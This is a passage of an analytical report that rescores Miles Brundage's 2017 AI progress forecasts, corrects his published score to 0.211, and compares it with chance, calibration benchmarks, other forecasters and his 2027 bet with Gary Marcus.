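Brundage had forecast only that an AI system would beat a professional, and by that standard the forecast came true 12 days before its deadline. He had set no rules about speed or cameras, and MaNa had agreed to play under the conditions DeepMind offered. ArtirKel was not convinced that the bet was lost, and Nintil still lists its outcome as "Unclear", on the grounds that the bet implicitly assumed a fair match and that AlphaStar might have won through superior speed. That is a reasonable objection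 to paying the $100.

DeepMind published a stronger result in *Nature* in October 2019. The new version had tighter limits on its speed and camera, and could play all three races. Irpan (2019) notes in *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions* that it reached Grandmaster, the top league, and won some games against professionals but lost others. Even then, Jon Dodge, an AI researcher quoted in Scientific American, had not expected AI to become essentially superhuman at the game for perhaps another couple of years. If the forecast had required a fair match, it would probably have been less than a year too early.

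### Brundage's account of his errors

The four 2017 forecasts that Brundage marked false all overestimated progress. This didn't greatly surprise him, because he considered himself optimistic about AI, and he resolved to adjust his expectations somewhat. He didn't want to overcorrect, because he thought underestimating progress was generally more dangerous. Most preparations for rapid progress, such as safety research or a stronger social safety net, would be useful even if progress was slow.

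He also pointed out that some of his forecasts could only miss in one direction. If a system had scored 500% on Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the forecast of over 120% would still have been true. This applies to more of the list than he suggested. All four misses were forecasts that something would happen by the end of the year, so none could have failed because progress was too fast. The forecasts that could have failed that way were the three Atari score ranges and the one about human-level AI, and he marked all of them true. The direction of his errors is therefore weak evidence that he was too optimistic. The fact that four forecasts failed, when he had considered each more likely than not to come true, is better evidence.

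Brundage thought he had deferred too much to a few optimistic experts when forecasting progress on speech recognition and Montezuma's Revenge. He spent much of his time with people who worried about the effects of AI on society, some of them because they expected rapid progress. He planned to seek out more sceptics. He also thought he had done better in areas he knew well, but the evidence for this is mixed. Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game, and Atari was the area he knew best, while his forecast for Labyrinth, which he knew less well, was one of his clearest successes.

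Brundage mistakenly treated the popularity of transfer learning as a sign that results were close. Looking back, he thought this was a poor signal because researchers often choose problems that are difficult and intellectually interesting as well as timely. The success of pretrained language models in 2018 suggests that the researchers had chosen a promising field, but their interest did little to help him predict which year it would produce results.

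## What the score of 0.22 shows and what it leaves out

Brundage's score of 0.22 is slightly too high because he included the forecast about two transfer learning techniques, which he had said he wouldn't count. The formula he typed into Wolfram Alpha, which he published, has twelve terms instead of eleven. The extra term is a 60% forecast marked false, which adds 0.36 to the total. Without it, his score is 0.211.

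| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Basis | Probability | Brundage's verdict | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median Atari score of 300–500% | Scores | 80% | True | 0.04 |
| Median Atari score of 400–500% | Scores | 60% | True | 0.16 |
| Mean Atari score of 1,500–4,000% | Scores | 60% | True | 0.16 |
| Faster Atari learning | Scores | 70% | True | 0.09 |
| Labyrinth scores over 120% | Scores | 60% | True | 0.16 |
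| Montezuma's Revenge score over 120% | Judgement | 70% | False | 0.49 |
| Impressive transfer learning | Judgement | 70% | False | 0.49 |
| Speech recognition essentially solved | Judgement | 60% | False | 0.36 |
| Deep learning in a top-three StarCraft program | Judgement | 60% | False | 0.36 |
| No human defeat of AlphaGo | Judgement | 90% | True | 0.01 |
| No human-level AI | Judgement | 95% | True | 0.0025 |
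| **Total** | | | | **2.3225** |
| **Average of 11** | | | | **0.211** |

The mistake made Brundage's forecasts look slightly less accurate than they were, and his post still gave the score as 0.22 in November 2026. He did not publish the corrected score or the calculations below that are based on it. They were made for this report from his stated probabilities and, except where noted, his own verdicts.

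The bet on a professional StarCraft player is missing from the table because it ran until the end of 2018. Including it would raise the average to 0.214. The dispute over who won doesn't affect this figure, since a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

### The comparison with chance

Brundage concluded that he had done "better than chance, but barely". By chance he meant answering 50% to every question, which avoids all risk and so isn't really guessing. A forecaster who knew nothing but gave probabilities as far from 50% as Brundage's would do much worse.

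If a coin flip had decided each question, a forecast of probability p would have had an expected squared error of (p² + (1 − p)²)/2, which is 0.26 for a 60% forecast and 0.41 for a 90% forecast. The expected average for Brundage's eleven forecasts would have been 0.307.

A perfectly calibrated forecaster can't expect a score of zero either. If an event really has probability p, the expected squared error is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 at 60% and 0.09 at 90%. Five of Brundage's forecasts were at 60%, so even if all his probabilities had been exactly right, his expected score would have been 0.193. His actual score of 0.211 is much closer to 0.193 than to 0.307.

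His total of four misses also looks respectable, since his probabilities implied 3.25. Three of his five 60% forecasts came true, as did all three at 80% or above. He did worst at 70%, where only one of three came true.

Another benchmark is a forecaster who knew that seven of the eleven events would happen, but not which ones. That forecaster would have given each event 64% and scored 0.231. Brundage also did slightly better than that.

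### How little eleven forecasts can settle

If the questions were independent, the score's standard deviation would be about 0.05 for a calibrated forecaster and 0.07 if coin flips decided the outcomes. A calibrated forecaster with Brundage's probabilities would score 0.211 or worse 39% of the time. Coin-flip outcomes would produce a score of 0.211 or better 12% of the time. So the score fits good calibration quite well, but luck could also explain it.

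The forecasts weren't fully independent. One forecast range for the median Atari score, 400% to 500%, lay inside another, 300% to 500%, so Ape-X's 434% settled both. The mean score forecast depended partly on the same progress. Related forecasts tend to come true or fail together, which makes the score more variable than these standard deviations suggest.

If Brundage had kept forecasting with the same mix of probabilities and the same average score, the gap between 0.211 and 0.193 would have reached two standard deviations only after about 350 questions, which would take more than thirty years at eleven a year. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites an estimate that even in a 50-question tournament, a forecaster whose probabilities contain a lot of random error would beat a perfect one 24% of the time.

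### Trends against judgement

The main lesson Brundage drew was that his forecasts from quantitative trends had done better than the others. The five based on published scores average 0.122, and the other six, which relied on judgement, average 0.285. The two easiest forecasts, on AlphaGo and human-level AI, improved the average of those six, and the other four all failed.

If the four misses had fallen at random among the eleven forecasts, the chance of all four landing in the judgement group would have been about 1 in 22. Patterns found after seeing the results normally deserve suspicion, but in 2015 Brundage had already cited research favouring quantitative forecasts, so he didn't invent the idea to fit his record.

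The grouping is debatable, though. Brundage also had access to published scores for Montezuma's Revenge, and that forecast counts as judgement only because he relied on optimistic experts. Moving it to the other group narrows the gap between the groups to 0.183 against 0.245.

Bellemare's objection about compute matters much more. If the three Atari score forecasts are counted as false at equal compute, the average for the score-based group rises to 0.322, worse than the judgement group, and the overall score rises to 0.302, almost exactly what coin flips would give. Brundage's lesson therefore holds for predictions of what laboratories will achieve with whatever resources they choose, but his record gives little evidence that he could predict improvements in the methods themselves.

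### Resolution and easy questions

Brundage resolved the forecasts himself and acknowledged that readers could "plug in different values" and reach different conclusions. This is worth doing because several verdicts were close.

| Change to Brundage's verdicts | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.211 |
| Transfer learning true | 0.190 |
| Deep learning in StarCraft true | 0.193 |
| Faster Atari learning false | 0.248 |
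| Three Atari score forecasts false | 0.302 |
| All four Atari forecasts false | 0.338 |

The figure for transfer learning also counts the forecast about the two techniques as a miss, because that forecast would then have been scored. The line for faster Atari learning is the most awkward. That forecast probably failed if either published figure for A3C's training data is right, and changing that result alone removes almost all of Brundage's advantage over answering 50% every time.

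Brundage showed no sign of consistently favouring himself, since he was strict on StarCraft and transfer learning. But he was more generous on Atari, where his judgment affected his score more. He blamed some of the uncertainty on AI researchers, who often left out details of how they had tested their systems.

The choice of questions matters just as much. Brundage pointed out that he could have lowered his score by adding forecasts that were almost certain. Ten more correct forecasts at 95% would have cut it to 0.112 without showing any more insight into AI. Leaving out the two forecasts he called freebies raises it to 0.257, slightly worse than the score for answering 50% to every question.

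### Other forecasters' scores

The score looks very similar to the 0.21 that Levermore calculated for the AI experts surveyed in 2016. AI Impacts, a research group, had asked these machine learning researchers when AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do various tasks, from folding laundry to winning the World Series of Poker. In early 2023, Levermore checked 32 of these tasks and judged that AI could do ten. The researchers' median answers had implied about nine.

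This doesn't mean that the researchers and Brundage were equally good forecasters. Levermore's method gave 24 of the tasks a probability of 10%, and a calibrated forecaster using his figures would expect a score of 0.125. The researchers were therefore much further from their expected score than Brundage was from his. But that is largely because Levermore rounded down, treating any probability from 10% to 49% as 10%. He warned that this penalised the researchers unfairly. Their questions also looked years ahead, while Brundage's covered one year. Forecasters can only be ranked if they answer the same questions, as Brundage noted people do in forecasting tournaments.

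The experts' score was also sensitive to individual verdicts. An earlier version of the analysis, AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, gives 0.19. The difference comes from one task, explaining how an AI system plays a game. Levermore later decided that AI could do it, which turned a 10% forecast from a success into a bad miss.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, offers a more recent comparison on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026). In January 2026 she chose five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones to which she gave about 20%. She checked them in August, with help from two AI models. AI had already completed a Pokémon game and got a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and she thought it could probably make a simple visual novel. It had also met one of the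 harder targets, at least "in spirit": writing a paper good enough for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal. It was still far from being able to organise a wedding.

Cotra estimated that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted, so she erred in the opposite direction to Brundage. The evidence is mainly the timing, since she had expected AI to complete one of the five harder tasks by December and it arguably had by August. The number of tasks completed doesn't by itself show that her probabilities were too low. She also noted that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

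Some of her previous forecasts had been too high and others too low. According to Planned Obsolescence, she overestimated progress on almost every benchmark in 2025, as Brundage had in several areas in 2017. But she predicted that the annualised revenue of leading AI companies would reach about $17 billion, and it reached $30.5 billion. She suspected that her starting figure was too low, which would explain part of the error.

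By 2026, underestimating AI had become the more common mistake. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had predicted slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated it even more. Brundage's overestimates in 2017 are therefore a poor guide to whether forecasters today should predict faster or slower progress.

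### The forecasts of 2016

The score covers only what Brundage predicted in January 2017 and leaves out several earlier predictions that were not yet due. In January 2016 he had tweeted that neural networks might be 100 times faster to train in about three years. He made this more precise in the 2017 supplement, predicting that new hardware and algorithms would match the results of early 2016 in a hundredth of the training time on at least eight of ten image recognition and language benchmarks chosen by experts.

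Brundage did not list the ten benchmarks on his blog or judge this forecast there. Progress in image recognition was certainly fast enough. A standard network called ResNet-50 took about 29 hours to train on eight graphics processors of a type released in 2016. In November 2018, researchers at Sony trained it in 224 seconds, more than 400 times faster, but they used 2,176 newer processors. This would have counted, because Brundage had specified elapsed time and set no limit on hardware. The difficulty, as with Ape-X, is that much of the gain came from using more machines. Without knowing which ten benchmarks he meant, we can't say whether eight would have passed.

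He also tweeted in January 2016 that massive progress in AI within about ten years was now "plausible enough to plan for". That period ended in January 2026. The prediction could hardly have failed, because something can be plausible and still not happen, but it was sound advice. In 2025, AI models performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. In September 2026, according to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, though formal validation could take several years. In December 2024, the median estimate among more than 1,000 AI researchers for when AI would solve such a problem was about 2054.

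In the same series of tweets, Brundage expected that "human-level AI" would look like a problematic threshold and that AI would be well past it in many domains. This also holds up well. Cotra's list shows how uneven AI's abilities had become, as AI could get perfect olympiad scores but couldn't organise a wedding. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection of forecasts, calls "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) a less and less useful term for a similar reason.

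Brundage also predicted in 2016 that Google, IBM, Facebook and others would have impressive but limited dialogue systems in a few years. Google's Meena and Facebook's BlenderBot, both from 2020, fit that description, although Brundage thought the prediction was probably too vague.

### The forecasts after 2017

Brundage ended his 2018 review with "To be continued", which he gave a confidence level of 70%. He was unsure whether he would write another list for 2018, but said he would try to make it more specific if he did. No such list appeared on the blog, where the review was still his latest post in 2026. Counting this as a failed forecast would raise his corrected score to 0.234, but he set no deadline and didn't say what would count as continuing.

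He did keep making predictions elsewhere, often in the looser style of his old tweets. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes his prediction that AI capabilities dangerous enough to cause a very serious incident would arrive in 2025, and judges it likely false. He also expected, "very roughly", something clearly superhuman in most respects by the end of 2027.

His most specific later forecast is a bet with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent sceptic of generative AI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (30 December 2024) lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning almost any new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and turning proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer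 can check.

Three much harder tasks require AI to write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, and make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, all with little or no human involvement. Since Brundage is allowed only two failures, AI must manage at least one of these three even if it does everything else.

If Brundage loses the bet, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. At those stakes, Brundage breaks even if his probability of winning is 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. This is only an indirect measure of what he believed, because both men promised to donate their stakes whoever won, so the result decides only the choice of charity. But they said the odds reflected his "strong confidence". In 2017 he never gave a probability above 80% that AI would achieve something, and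 his two forecasts at 90% or more were both about things that would not happen.

The bet's terms avoid some of the problems of the 2017 forecasts. A panel of judges will decide the outcome, so Brundage won't be resolving his own forecast. The tasks exclude robotics, partly because he had paid less attention to it. The bet also specifies resources, counting a task if AI could do it with roughly $1 million of compute and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has tried. The judges will still need a lot of discretion to decide what is worthy of a Pulitzer.

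Other forecasters were much less confident than Brundage at the start. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance of winning. At the end of that year, Marcus wrote in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026* that no system had solved more than four of the tasks, and maybe none had solved any. Marcus is not neutral, but *2025 in AI predictions* broadly agreed, saying that AI could perhaps do the reading task but could not do any four of the tasks.

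Progress in mathematics during 2026 has probably helped Brundage's case, at least on checking proofs by computer and perhaps on scientific discovery. OpenAI released a large set of new mathematical results in October. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that the system behind them might be a real step towards AGI, or a clever use of proof-checking software that would not work outside mathematics. The bet runs until the end of 2027, and the judges may then take months to decide.
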